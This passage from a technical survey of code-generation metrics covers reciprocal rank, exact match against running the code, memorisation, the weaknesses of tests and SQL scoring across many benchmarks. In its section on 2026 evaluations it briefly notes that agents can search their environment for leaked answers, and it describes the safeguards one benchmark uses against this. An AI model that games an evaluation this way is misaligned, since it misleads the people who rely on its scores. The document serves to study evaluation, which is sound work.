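1. `i = i + 1`
2. `i += 2`
3. `i += 1`

The first candidate is correct, so the reciprocal rank would be 1 if correctness were determined by running tests, but it is 1/3 when candidates are compared with the reference. EM on the first candidate would be 0, so reciprocal rank gives partial credit, but only because the system happened to include the reference's wording among its candidates.

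A second system that offers `i += 2` first and `i += 1` second scores 1/2, higher than the first system, even though its top suggestion is wrong. Each correct alternative that a system lists ahead of the reference lowers its score. With four ahead of the reference, the score is 1/5, although a programmer could accept any of the first five suggestions.

If the references are correct, an MRR computed from them is a lower bound on the MRR from accepting every correct answer, because accepting more answers can only move the first accepted one up the list or leave it where it is. As with EM, the size of the gap depends on how many ways there are to write the answer. Weyssow and colleagues accepted only the exact name that a metamodel's designer had chosen. They describe this scoring as conservative and expect better results if partly correct names and names with the same meaning also counted.

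### Cutoffs, duplicates and the order of samples

The cutoff creates a sudden drop in score at the end of the list. Under MRR@3, moving the reference from fourth place to third adds 0.33, twice as much as moving it from third to second. Under MRR@10, moving it from eleventh to tenth adds 0.10, about nine times as much as moving it from tenth to ninth. This drop produces the large final weights in the table above.

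Changing the cutoff can reverse which of two systems scores higher. Suppose one system puts the reference first on 40% of tasks and fourth on the other 60%, while another puts it first on 45% and never lists it otherwise. With a cutoff of K = 3, the second system leads by 0.45 to 0.40, but with K = 4, the first leads by 0.55 to 0.45.

Such reversals become less likely as K grows, because low ranks add little to MRR. Extending the list beyond K can raise MRR by at most (1 − Acc(K))/(K+1). If the reference is in the top ten on 80% of tasks, the gain is at most 0.2/11, or about 0.02. For class names in the metamodel experiments, lengthening the list from 5 candidates to 20 raised recall from 45.5% to 52.4%, while MRR stayed at 0.42 to two decimal places.

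A language model asked for several completions often produces the same line more than once, and these duplicates can push the reference down the list. If the same wrong line takes the first two places and the reference is third, the reciprocal rank is 1/3, but removing the repeat raises it to 1/2. With a cutoff, repeats can push the reference off the list. An editor would normally show each suggestion once, so it makes sense to remove duplicates before scoring. Papers should state whether they did so, and whether two lines that differ only in spacing counted as duplicates.

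Samples from a language model often come in no particular order, so their reciprocal rank depends on chance. If three of ten sampled programs are correct, the reciprocal rank averages 0.54 over all possible orders. In a random order, the probability that the first k places include a correct program is pass@k. The average is therefore the weighted sum from the start of this section with pass@k in place of Acc(k). It measures how many of the samples are correct and contains no information about ranking.

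Random ordering provides a baseline for MRR. If exactly one of ten candidates is the reference, the expected reciprocal rank under random ordering is 0.29, so a model with an MRR of 0.29 on such lists does no better than shuffling. With 60 candidates, the baseline is 0.08. When a model gives several candidates the same score, averaging the reciprocal rank over the possible orders of the tied candidates is fairer than keeping whatever order the sorting program produced.

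### The dispute over averaging reciprocal ranks

Researchers in information retrieval, the study of search systems, disagree about whether to average reciprocal ranks at all. Their argument is about document search, but it applies equally to code.

Fuhr (2017), in *Some Common Mistakes In IR Evaluation, And How They Can Be Avoided*, states the objection as "Thou shalt not compute MRR". In his example, system A finds the first relevant document at ranks 1, 2 and 4 on three queries, and system B finds it at rank 2 every time. A has the higher MRR (0.58 against 0.50) even though its average rank is worse (2.33 against 2).

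Fuhr's deeper objection is that reciprocal rank is only an ordinal scale, so it shouldn't be averaged. An ordinal scale gives only an order, like first, second and third in a race. On an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, equal differences mean the same thing everywhere. In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales by the operations they allow, permitting medians on both of these but averages only on interval scales and above. With reciprocal ranks, the difference between first and second place is 0.5, the same as the difference between second place and not finding the document at all. Fuhr would average the ranks instead, so that a mean of 3 represents three times the ideal effort.

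Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr (2021), in *Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation*, built this into a general theory. They call a statement "meaningful" if rescaling the numbers in a way the scale permits cannot change whether it is true. "Paris is colder than Rome on average" is meaningful because converting Celsius to Fahrenheit cannot reverse it. An ordinal scale permits any rescaling that keeps the order, and such a rescaling can change which of two averages is higher. The paper's example compares two wineries whose bottles fall into classes of sweetness. If each class is numbered by the upper limit of its sugar content, the first winery has the higher average, 14.6 against 14.2. Squaring those numbers keeps the classes in order but puts the second winery ahead, 534.2 to 305.8.

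One proposed remedy for uneven spacing is to list every score a metric can produce and space the scores evenly. For a list of three results, the possible reciprocal ranks of 0, 1/3, 1/2 and 1 become 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. On several TREC collections, replacing seven common metrics with evenly spaced versions changed an average of 25% of the decisions about which systems differed significantly. The spacing therefore matters in practice, but this result doesn't show which version gave the right answers.

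The IR researcher Tetsuya Sakai replied to Fuhr in 2020 that reciprocal rank is useful in practice, and asked why the two gaps of 0.5 could not match what users feel. Moffat (2022) developed this into a full defence in *Batch Evaluation Metrics in Information Retrieval*. He imagines a search company whose users would pay 1 cent for a results page with the right answer first, half a cent if it is second, a third of a cent if third, and so on. The pages for ten sample queries are worth 6.75 cents in total. Dividing that sum of money by ten gives an average of 0.675 cents per page, which is the same number as the MRR.

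Moffat thinks a score needs only a good argument that it reflects how users value each list. In his view, the possible values don't have to be evenly spaced. The first days of the months are unevenly spaced, but they can still be measured in seconds. He also thinks even spacing models users poorly, because a drop from rank 99 to rank 100 then lowers the score as much as a drop from rank 1 to rank 2.

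Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr (2022), in *Response to Moffat’s Comment on “Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation”*, replied that Moffat had misunderstood both "interval scale" and "meaningful". In the theory they use, even spacing follows from one of the axioms that define an interval scale, so a good reason for choosing the numbers does not make them one. A statement is "meaningful" if it still holds after the numbers are rescaled, regardless of how sensible the numbers seem. They add that even spacing preserves a metric's ordering of the lists, and that they never claimed it describes users better.

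Ferrante and colleagues accept a version of rank-biased precision in which each place counts half as much as the one above it. Moffat points out that if a query has only one relevant document, this metric gives 1/2 for first place, 1/4 for second and nearly 0 for a very low place. The gap between first and second is the same as the gap between second and nothing, just as with reciprocal rank. Ferrante and colleagues reply that a scale has to work for all queries, including those with many relevant documents, and that nobody makes a separate scale of length for regions where the trees are short. Their reply is weaker for code completion, where nearly every task has a single reference.

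Moffat (2023) returned to the question in *Categorical, Ratio, and Professorial Data* after, by his account, the chairs of a 2023 European IR conference had asked senior reviewers to check papers against guidelines that questioned averaging reciprocal ranks. His essay is a quiz in which eight professors earn $700, $700, $750, $750, $750, $850, $1,000 and $1,000 a week, and the reader has to give the average. Most people would answer $812.50. Ferro told him by email that if these four salary levels are the only ones possible, one should not compute an average, because the levels are unevenly spaced. Moffat then asks the same question about eight reciprocal ranks with an average of 0.5, and Ferro's answer is the same.

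The salary example counts strongly against the strict rule. Eight times $812.50 is $6,500, which is what the university pays each week, and adding salary levels that nobody earns would not make that total any more valid. But the example supports MRR only if reciprocal ranks measure something, as salaries do. Moffat accepts this condition. He calls reciprocal rank "a relatively blunt instrument" and wants researchers who use it to explain why it suits their users. Papers on code often omit this explanation. Weyssow and colleagues, for example, introduce MRR as a widely used metric and give no evidence that programmers value first place twice as much as second.

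### Both positions on one example

With one reference per task, the evenly spaced score gives a reference in place r a value of (K + 1 − r)/K. The average over tasks is the plain average of Acc(1) to Acc(K), so for K = 3, each of the three accuracies has a weight of 1/3. MRR is also an average of top-k accuracies, so the practical difference between the two scores is in the weights.

Take one system that puts the reference first on 70% of tasks and misses it on the rest, and another that always puts it second:

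| Score | First on 70%, otherwise missing | Always second |
|---|---|---|
| MRR@3 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| MRR@10 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Evenly spaced, K = 3 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Evenly spaced, K = 10 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

With K = 10, MRR and the evenly spaced score rank the two systems in opposite orders. This supports Ferrante and colleagues' warning that a conclusion drawn from MRR may depend on the spacing of the scores. But the evenly spaced score also reverses the order of the systems between K = 3 and K = 10, although neither system has changed, because second place is worth 2/3 of first place on a list of three and 9/10 on a list of ten. Fuhr's average rank has the same problem, because it depends on the rank chosen for missing references. The first system is ahead with an average of 1.9 against 2.0 if they count as fourth, but well behind with an average of 4.0 if they count as eleventh.

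Which system is better depends only on how much second place is worth, if first place is worth 1 and a missing reference is worth 0. If second place is worth more than 0.70, the system that always comes second is better. Second place is worth 0 in an editor that shows a single suggestion, and may be worth close to 1 in a short menu. We can't derive this value from a theory of scales, so Moffat is right that it has to come from users. One way to estimate it would be to use records of how far down a list programmers look.

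If one system's top-k accuracy is at least as high as another's for every k, the first system will score at least as high under MRR, under even spacing and under any other score that never gives a lower place more credit than a higher one. This result passes Ferrante and colleagues' test, since no rescaling that keeps the order can reverse it. In Fuhr's example, system A's top-k accuracies for k from 1 to 4 are 33%, 67%, 67% and 100%, and system B's are 0%, 100%, 100% and 100%. A is ahead at k = 1 and B at k = 2 and 3, which is why MRR favours A and the average rank favours B. When the accuracies cross like this, naming a winner requires an argument for the weights behind the score.

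## Exact match compared with running the code

When a benchmark scores the same generated code both by exact match (EM) and by running it, the gap between the two scores shows how many working answers EM rejects. Two benchmarks made from computational notebooks score code both ways. A notebook is a document in which a data analyst writes code in short cells and sees each cell's output underneath. An evaluator can run a system's cell in place of the original and compare the outputs without writing tests.

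### How many working answers exact match rejects

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Execution-based Evaluation for Data Science Code Generation Models*, built the ExeDS set from 534 data science problems in 278 GitHub notebooks. The system sees the earlier cells and a short description, and has to write a cell that took the original author at most five lines. Its answer is correct if it prints the same output as the reference, with numbers rounded to two decimal places.

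| Model | EM | Same output as the reference |
|---|---|---|
| JuPyT5 | 6.2% | 31.6% |
| Codex | 0.0% | 27.7% |
| PyMT5 | 2.8% | 19.7% |
| GPT-neo, 2.7 billion parameters | 0.4% | 13.3% |
| CodeGPT-adapted | 3.3% | 13.1% |
| CodeGPT | 1.5% | 12.7% |
| GPT-neo, 1.3 billion parameters | 0.0% | 10.7% |
| GPT-neo, 125 million parameters | 0.0% | 1.5% |

Codex had the same EM score as the two smallest GPT-neo models, although only JuPyT5 produced the right output more often than Codex. Every model except Codex was trained further on roughly 120,000 notebook cells, which gave those models a chance to learn how notebook authors write. Even JuPyT5, which scored best on both metrics, had a match rate of only about 20%.

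Comparing outputs also produces some false negatives. Huang, Wang and colleagues examined 50 of JuPyT5's answers that had the wrong output. In 8% of them, the code solved the task but never printed the result, and another 24% printed too much. JuPyT5's real accuracy was therefore probably a little above 31.6%, which would make its match rate even lower.

*Contextualized Data-Wrangling Code Generation in Computational Notebooks* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger comparison with newer models. Data wrangling means getting a raw table into the form that an analysis needs, for example by removing duplicates or adding a column. In each of the 1,654 test problems, the system receives the earlier notebook cells and the table before and after the change, and must write the code that makes the change. The reference solutions average 41 tokens. An answer is correct if it produces the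 same table as the reference solution.

Their 18 models fall into three groups, according to how they learned the task:

| Training | Models | EM | Same table as the reference | Match rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights trained on the benchmark's notebooks | 6 | 14.0–21.3% | 28.9–42.2% | 48–50% |
| Small add-ons trained on the same notebooks | 5 | 16.8–19.3% | 43.9–50.5% | 36–41% |
| No training, two examples in the prompt | 7 | 1.0–11.1% | 4.9–51.6% | 14–24% |

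The more a model had trained on these notebooks, the more often its correct answers matched the reference word for word. As a result, ranking by EM reverses the order of the two best-known entries. DataCoder, a small model that Huang, Guo and colleagues designed for the task, has an EM of 21.3%, almost twice GPT-4's 11.1%. But GPT-4 produced the right table on 51.6% of problems, compared with 42.2% for DataCoder. About 46% of the GPT-4 answers that failed exact match produced the right table.

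The fully trained models have nearly equal match rates, and EM ranks all six in the same order as running the code does. In the group with add-ons, match rates vary by four points, enough to reverse the order of the bottom three. CodeGen-6B, DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B and Mistral-7B have EM scores of 17.8%, 17.2% and 16.8%, but solved 43.9%, 45.2% and 46.1% of the problems.

EM also measured changes to a single system well. When Huang, Guo and colleagues hid the column names from DataCoder, its EM fell by 30% (from 21.3% to 14.9%) and the share of correct tables fell by 33% (from 42.2% to 28.2%). The EM scores alone would have led a reader to the right conclusion about column names, though not about DataCoder and GPT-4.

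### Ranking systems and judging single answers

Two metrics agree at the system level if they rank systems in the same order, and at the item level if they give the same result for individual answers. They can agree closely at one level and poorly at the other.

Le Hai, Nguyen and Bui (2024), in *On the Impacts of Contexts on Repository-Level Code Generation*, found such a case with RepoExec, a benchmark of 355 Python functions that often call other code in the same project. They compared pass@1 with BLEU, edit similarity and CodeBLEU, but did not measure EM. CodeBLEU followed pass@1 most closely, with a correlation of 0.92 across models (a correlation of 1 would put all the models on a straight line). But the CodeBLEU scores of correct and incorrect solutions overlapped heavily, so a single score is weak evidence of whether a function works.

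A made-up example shows how both can be true. Suppose correct answers average 0.6 on some similarity score and wrong answers average 0.4, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in each group. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random correct answer beats a random wrong one only 76% of the time. But a system's average score is

0.4 + 0.2 × pass rate

which is 0.44 for a system that passes 20% of tasks and 0.48 for one that passes 40%. Over 355 tasks, chance moves each average by only about 0.01, so the better system comes out ahead more than 99% of the time. Averaging removes the noise in single scores.

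It does not remove a difference in style. The example assumes that correct answers from both systems are equally similar to the references, which is not always true. In *REPOFORMER*, Wu, Ahmad and colleagues (2024) trained models to decide when to look up code elsewhere in a project, using edit similarity to label the training examples. On function completion, their 3-billion-parameter model had almost the same edit similarity as StarCoder, a 16-billion-parameter model that always looked code up (60.6 against 61.0 out of 100). But the smaller model passed the tests on 33.0% of functions, compared with 42.9% for StarCoder.

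ODEX, a set of 945 questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow, gives more evidence that similarity metrics and tests agree only weakly on individual answers. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Execution-Based Evaluation for Open-Domain Code Generation*, had students write tests for the answers, which use 79 libraries. They scored three versions of Codex by pass@1 and by five similarity metrics, again without EM. The similarity metrics ranked the models slightly differently from pass@1, and BLEU scores were about the same for answers that passed the tests and answers that failed.

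Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Codev-Bench*, reached a more negative conclusion about similarity at the system level. Their benchmark asks for blocks of code from ten recent Python projects, and they scored 16 models by edit similarity and pass@1, also without EM. The correlation between the two depended on the setting:

| What the model had to complete | Correlation across models |
|---|---|
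| A whole block, with the rest of the file visible | 0.793 |
| Part of a block | 0.991 |
| A block with some or all of the following code missing | 0.529 |
| A whole block, with similar functions from the project in the prompt | 0.822 |

Pan and colleagues conclude from this that edit similarity usually fails to reflect the quality of a completion. That seems overstated, since correlations of 0.79 and 0.82 are not far below the 0.92 that Le Hai and colleagues call strong. The 0.529 comes from a setting in which no model passed more than 8% of the tests, so there was little variation for any metric to track. The 0.991 may be unusually high because a fifth of the references in that setting are empty. When the reference is empty, any text a model writes has an edit similarity of 0 and is also likely to be wrong.

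The system-level correlation between EM and running the code, calculated from the notebook results, is 0.73 across the 18 data-wrangling models and 0.58 across the eight models on ExeDS. A non-match on an individual item is a poor indicator of whether the code works, as GPT-4's answers show.

### Why lines get exact match and functions get tests

Benchmarks for code completion often use both kinds of metric, but on different tasks. For RepoCoder, Zhang and colleagues used single lines and 1,600 calls to functions defined in the same eight projects. They scored both sets by EM and edit similarity, as was customary in earlier work. For a third set, they removed 373 whole function bodies of 3 to 30 lines and ran the projects' own unit tests (small tests of individual functions). They considered tests more reliable but slow and computationally demanding, so they drew these functions from six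 other projects that were small and easy to install.

Length is one reason for the split, since few correct 20-line functions will be identical to the reference. A function also has inputs and a return value that a test can check, whereas a single line usually can't run without the code around it. Even for functions, suitable tests are scarce. Le Hai and colleagues note that DevEval's developers, working on an earlier benchmark, had to discard over 99% of the functions they found because they lacked tests.

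The two kinds of metric can still support each other. Zhang and colleagues studied retrieval, in which the system searches the project for code similar to the unfinished part and adds it to the model's prompt. Wu, Ahmad and colleagues used the same kind of split:

| Model | Lines, EM | Calls, EM | Functions, passing tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, current file only | 40.6% | 34.1% | 23.3% |
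| GPT-3.5-Turbo, two rounds of retrieval | 56.8% | 49.2% | 42.6% |
| StarCoder, current file only | 55.3% | 44.5% | 34.7% |
| StarCoder, with retrieval | 61.3% | 51.1% | 42.9% |

Retrieval helped both models on all three tasks, so its benefit is not limited to wording. But the functions come from different projects than the lines, and nobody ran the lines, so the match rate for single lines is unknown. Without that rate, the share of the EM gain that comes from more correct code is also unknown.

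### Exact match in a 2026 study of retrieval

This matters for research that relies on EM to compare versions of a retrieval system. Before a system can search a project, it has to cut the files into pieces, called chunks. Wu, Jahangirova and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Chunking Affect Retrieval-Augmented Code Completion?*, compared four ways of doing so. They combined each with several search methods, models and size limits, for a total of 864 settings. They used the lines and calls from RepoCoder, and also CrossCodeEval, a benchmark of completions that depend on other files. The table gives the average EM for each method:

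| How the files are cut | RepoCoder calls | RepoCoder lines | CrossCodeEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 34.1% | 43.8% | 9.1% |
| One function per chunk | 42.3% | 51.3% | 24.2% |
| Class headers and function signatures, without bodies | 45.9% | 54.8% | 27.7% |
| Pieces of the syntax tree, merged to a similar size | 45.9% | 56.5% | 28.2% |
| Overlapping windows of a fixed size | 46.2% | 56.9% | 28.4% |

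Cutting by function, which Google's advice to programmers recommends as one option, did worst everywhere. The simplest method, fixed windows, did best.

Wu, Jahangirova and colleagues chose EM so that their results could be compared with earlier work on both benchmarks. They acknowledge that EM gives no credit for correct code that differs from the reference, and that this could put function chunks in particular at a disadvantage. As a check, they also measured edit similarity and the share of the reference that a completion reproduces before its first wrong character. That share was 46% with fixed windows and 38% with function chunks, and both measures ranked the four methods in the same order as EM. They conclude that EM reflects the real order of quality.

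These checks can't rule out an effect of style, because they compare the output with the same reference. If the project uses `resize(img, 64)` and the model writes `resize(image=img, size=64)`, the model scores lower on all three measures, though both calls may do the same thing. A retrieved chunk that contains a similar call shows the model which form the project uses. Zhang and colleagues found that the most helpful snippets contained statements like the missing one or examples of the function being called, and that retrieval helped less in projects with little repeated code. Some of this copying makes the code more correct, since a model can't guess the name of a function it has never seen, but some of it only makes the wording match the reference.

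Results from the 2026 study hint that wording affects scores. Without retrieval, three of the five models scored below 3.1% on CrossCodeEval, including the newest, Qwen3.5-9B, at 2.4%. Wu, Jahangirova and colleagues worried that these models had little information about the expected style of completion and that retrieval might be supplying it, so they left the three out of their CrossCodeEval results.

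If a gain in EM came only from style, accuracy would stay the same and the match rate would rise by the same proportion as EM. Retrieval raises EM on lines from 43.8% to 56.9%, so the match rate would have to rise by 30%, for example from 60% to 78%. That is a lot to attribute to style alone, and the function tests in the previous table show that retrieval also makes code more correct. The advantage of fixed windows over function chunks would need a rise of only 11%, for example from 60% to about 67%, which is easier to believe. Among the top three methods, EM on calls differs by less than half a point, which a rise in the match rate from 60% to 60.5% would produce. These differences are statistically significant, but a significance test can't separate a consistent effect on style from a consistent effect on correctness.

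The recommendation against function chunks is therefore plausible but not settled, and the order of the other three is weak evidence of which produces the most working code. Running the completed lines in the projects with suitable tests would help answer both questions.

### Whether memorised code inflates exact match

Zhang and colleagues guarded against memorised answers by choosing projects newer than their models' training data, but this safeguard no longer works for newer models. The five models in the chunking study came out between November 2023 and February 2026, and Wu, Jahangirova and colleagues accept that all five may have trained on the test projects. They argue that this raises every chunking method's score equally for a given model. That is roughly right, since a model that has memorised a line will write it whichever chunks it is given. Memorised lines should therefore shrink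 the differences between chunking methods rather than reverse them, but they could still distort comparisons between models.

A model can match the reference without having memorised it. *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* (2024) points out that if the only sensible completion is a closing bracket, a model will produce it whether or not it has seen the file. That paper therefore compares the model with a control model that did not train on the examples. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) makes the same kind of comparison and finds that the control model also reproduces a good deal of the code nearly word for word, perhaps because the code is predictable or because the control has seen a near-copy elsewhere. Only matches beyond the control's level count as memorised. That excess was up to 50% lower for a model with 7 billion parameters than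 for a larger one trained on the same data, so memorisation may favour larger models in an EM ranking.

*Code2LoRA* tests whether its method's lead on EM depends on repeating answers seen in training. On answers that never appeared in its training data, the method scored 50.5%, against 42.2% for full retraining and 32.8% for the unadapted model, so its lead does not depend on such repetition. Of the method's correct answers, 60.0% had appeared in training, but the share was higher for a control that had never trained on that data. Answers that appear in the training data are often common ones, such as `None`, that any model would get right.

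Recent models show clear signs of memorisation when they generate whole projects. *E2E-SWE* (2026) has models build a working codebase from a specification based on a public project, then measures how many of the 12-token sequences in the generated code also occur in the original. For Claude Fable 5, the overlap was above 50% on 30 of 186 tasks and reached 98% on one. For the smaller Claude Sonnet 5, it was above 50% on only two. However, a large overlap did not guarantee that the model had solved the task.

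*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), an evaluation of agents that work on existing projects, has a similar result. It compares pass@1 on projects that a model can reproduce almost word for word with pass@1 on the rest:

| Model | Memorised projects | Difference in pass@1 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56 | −4.6 points | −17.6 to +7.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33 | +8.9 points | −4.6 to +21.9 |
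| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18 | +10.6 points | −7.3 to +28.4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 19 | −7.2 points | −24.4 to +10.5 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, but the intervals are too wide to rule out an advantage of ten points or more for three of the four models.

These results suggest that memorization inflates EM more than it inflates test results. Memorized text directly raises similarity to the reference, but it helps with a test only if the memorized code also does what the task asks. Nobody has yet measured the size of this effect on the usual line-completion benchmarks. Still, there is reason to distrust EM comparisons between an old model and a new one on projects that only the new one could have been trained on.

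### What running the code costs

Tests also have weaknesses. The best evidence concerns SWE-bench, which gives a system a real bug report from a Python project and runs the developers' tests on the system's fix, or patch. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) found patches that passed all the developers' tests but were wrong. Of those that were certainly wrong, 36.4% were wrong because of a faulty extra change. Scores were also higher when evaluators skipped test files that the developers' original fix had not touched.

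*SWE-ABS* (2026) describes a way to strengthen such tests. The method generates tests for code that the patch affects but the old tests never reach. It then produces plausible wrong patches that pass the existing tests, and adds tests that catch them. The audit *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (November 2026) reports that the stronger tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed the old tests, or about 20%.

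Some of those rejections may be wrong. Before its main evaluation, SWE-ABS inspected all 500 tasks and found that the new tests in 53 of them depended on particular behaviour of the reference patch. It revised or removed these tests. The audit adds that OpenAI found tests tied to one implementation and tests for requirements that the bug report never mentioned. Like EM, such tests produce false negatives.

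Automatic test writing can easily introduce this fault. For RepoExec, Le Hai and colleagues had language models write an average of 99 tests per function. Where a test expected the wrong value, their software ran the reference function and inserted whatever it returned. Solutions must then match the reference even where the description leaves the behaviour open. But a second round of test writing also raised the share of lines the tests reach from 92% to 96% and exposed wrong solutions, which lowered pass@1 by more than 5%. Shorter code may need fewer tests. On ODEX, one randomly chosen test per problem gave nearly the same accuracy as all of them, though the problems had fewer than two tests on average.

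Code that passes its tests can also be poor, and comparing it with the reference solution can reveal problems that the tests miss. Some models passed by rewriting functions that the project already had, so Le Hai and colleagues looked at the project code that the reference solution used and measured how much of it each model also used. With the same prompt format, DeepSeek-R1 passed more often than GPT-4o (42.6% against 37.1%) but reused less of that code (70.9% against 81.4%).

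Some code can't run without preparation. To test ODEX answers that send a request to a website, Wang and colleagues had to simulate the website's reply. For code that picks a random number, they could check only that the number was in the right range. Many fragments had no defined inputs, so the students first had to wrap them in functions.

Whole projects are even harder to run. Le Hai and colleagues used only projects whose required libraries a tool could identify automatically, and ran each test ten times to find those with inconsistent results. Pan and colleagues had a language model read each project's instructions, write the installation commands and try again when they failed. They too kept only projects with a simple set-up. Evaluations that run code therefore tend to cover small projects that are easy to set up.

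EM still has some maintenance problems, however. Wu, Jahangirova and colleagues had to drop 728 (27%) of the 2,665 Python tasks in CrossCodeEval because the projects or the versions they needed were no longer public.

### How evaluations score code in 2026

Evaluations of the strongest models now mostly run the generated code, despite the extra work. SWE-bench runs the developers' tests, and *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* reports pass@1. Exact match would be useless for scoring whole codebases, and *E2E-SWE* instead counts solved tasks, using similarity to the original code only to detect memorisation.

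Agents also create a new problem for evaluation because they can search their environment for the answer. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* gives each agent a copy of the project with later versions, caches and passwords removed, and uses scripts to check that nothing has leaked. A model that completes one line from a fixed prompt can't search for the answer. EM remains a primary metric for that kind of completion, as in the chunking study of May 2026.

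## Database queries scored by matching, by execution and by experts

Researchers have examined exact match most closely in text-to-SQL, the task of translating questions into SQL queries. Generated queries are easy to check by execution, because they usually run in seconds on the benchmark's database and a script can compare their results with those of the reference queries. Many teams also publish the queries their systems wrote, so others can rescore them with new methods. Researchers have now scored text-to-SQL outputs by exact set match (ESM), by execution and, on a smaller scale, by expert judgment.

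Most of the evidence comes from two benchmarks. *Spider* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) has 10,181 questions about 200 databases and 5,693 different reference queries, all written by 11 college students. The best system at the time scored 12.4% on exact matching. BIRD followed in 2023 with 12,751 pairs of questions and queries on 95 larger databases. *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs*, the BIRD paper, describes the contents of these databases as often messy. BIRD's leaderboard uses execution accuracy.

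### How exact set match compares two queries

ESM compares queries clause by clause and ignores the order of the parts within a clause. The clauses include SELECT (which columns to return), WHERE (which rows to keep) and ORDER BY (how to sort them). *SyntaxSQLNet* (2018) explains that a query scores 1 only if every clause is right. The survey *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026) still lists exact match among the standard metrics, but defines it as requiring a query identical to the reference, and gives reordered conditions as an example of a difference it wrongly penalizes.

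ESM can reject a correct query because its clauses differ from those of the reference query. *ETM* (Ascoli, Kandikonda and Choi, 2024) gives two queries for the weight of the heaviest dog. `SELECT MAX(weight) FROM dogs` selects the largest weight, while `SELECT weight FROM dogs ORDER BY weight DESC LIMIT 1` sorts the weights from largest to smallest and keeps the first. Both return the same number whenever the table contains at least one dog, but ESM counts them as a mismatch, which is a false negative.

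Execution tends to err the other way, as in this pair from the same paper:

```
SELECT name FROM dogs;
SELECT name FROM dogs WHERE age < 10;
```

If the question asks for the names of all the dogs, the second query is wrong. But no dog in this database is 10 or older, so its age filter removes nothing and both queries return the same results. Scoring by execution therefore marks the wrong query as correct, which is a false positive.

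Scores also depend on how query results are compared. BIRD ignores row order and duplicate rows. *UniQL* (2026), a benchmark covering several SQL dialects, counts duplicates and checks row order when the query specifies it, so it rejects some answers that BIRD would accept.

ESM also has false positives, because Spider's script skips parts of the query. It never compares join conditions, so a query that links dogs to breeds by matching breed codes matches one that compares a breed code with a breed name, although the second will normally find nothing. The script ignores the number after LIMIT, so a request for the latest two dates matches a request for the latest one. It also ignores parentheses, which can change which rows a combination of AND and OR selects. An ESM score can therefore be higher than the true accuracy, whereas a score based on string identity could not be if the references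 were correct.

### A comparison of 21 systems in 2020

Zhong and colleagues measured the errors of both metrics on 21 sets of queries that teams had submitted to Spider's leaderboard. No program can decide equivalence for every pair of queries, so they approximated it with many databases instead of one. For each of the 1,034 reference queries, they proceeded in three steps:

1. They wrote a program that produced "neighbours" of the reference, 94 on average, by changing one number, piece of text, comparison or column name, or by deleting part of the query.
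2. They filled 1,000 random databases with data of the right types. They also planted the constants from the reference and close variants of them, such as 35 for a query that mentions 34.
3. They kept a database only if it told the reference apart from a neighbour that none of the databases kept so far could distinguish.

This left an average of 42 databases per query. Spider's original databases failed to distinguish 5% of the neighbours from the reference, compared with fewer than 1% for the 1,000 random databases. Most of the neighbours that the random databases missed turned out to be equivalent to the reference.

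A suite that catches artificial errors might still miss the errors real systems make. To check this, Zhong and colleagues examined 100 queries that ESM marked wrong but the suite accepted, and found all 100 equivalent to the reference.

Measured against the suite, ESM produced false negatives on 2.6% of questions on average (the abstract gives 2.5%) and on 8.1% for the worst-affected system. On questions that Spider classes as hard, the worst case was 12.1%. These are percentages of all questions, not just of correct answers. Running the queries only on Spider's original databases produced false positives on 6.5% of questions on average and on 9.0% at worst.

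Execution on one database made more errors than ESM, but it ranked the systems better. Zhong and colleagues measured this with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two metrics put every pair of systems in the same order and −1 if they disagree on every pair. Tau was 0.98 for execution and 0.91 for ESM. Leaving ties aside, execution put about 2 of the 210 pairs in the wrong order and ESM about 9. Execution probably ranked the systems better because its errors varied less between them, and an error that raises every score equally doesn't change the ranking. The standard deviation across systems was 1.0 points for execution's errors and 1.7 for ESM's false negatives.

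The ESM errors particularly hurt one strong submission, which answered 61% of the questions correctly. ESM scored it 8 points too low, equivalent to roughly one in eight of its correct queries, and ranked five less accurate submissions above it.

All of these ESM figures come from a version that Zhong and colleagues repaired to compare join conditions. With the official script, tau fell to 0.40, so about 30% of pairs of systems were in the wrong order. For these 21 systems, a mistake in the script distorted the ranking more than the metric's strictness did. Zhong and colleagues also expected ESM to get worse as systems improved and wrote more complex queries.

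### Fine-tuned and prompted systems

The next generation of systems bore this out. Some are fine-tuned, meaning that a model has trained further on the benchmark's own questions and reference queries. Others prompt a general model such as GPT-4 with instructions and sometimes a few examples. Ascoli and colleagues scored eight such systems on Spider's development set by execution, by ESM and by a new metric of their own, tree matching:

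| System | Type | Execution | ESM | Tree matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperSQL | Prompted | 86.1% | 72.1% | 75.1% |
| CodeS | Fine-tuned | 83.5% | 79.4% | 76.6% |
| DAIL-SQL | Prompted | 82.9% | 70.0% | 71.5% |
| RESDSQL with NatSQL | Fine-tuned | 82.8% | 80.5% | 74.9% |
| DIN-SQL | Prompted | 81.7% | 60.1% | 64.7% |
| Graphix with PICARD | Fine-tuned | 80.1% | 77.1% | 72.3% |
| C3 | Prompted | 79.8% | 46.9% | 59.8% |
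| RASAT with PICARD | Fine-tuned | 76.7% | 75.2% | 69.3% |

(Ascoli and colleagues describe SuperSQL as a hybrid of the two types but group its scores with the prompted systems.)

SuperSQL leads RESDSQL by 3.3 points on execution and trails it by 8.4 on ESM. Every fine-tuned system beats every prompted one on ESM, even RASAT, the fine-tuned system that comes last on execution. Across all eight systems, the rank correlation between the two metrics is only 0.24. Within each type, the two rankings nearly match, differing only in the order of the top two fine-tuned systems. The notebook benchmarks showed the same pattern, where EM was reliable for comparing systems that had learned the task in the same way but misleading for comparisons between groups.

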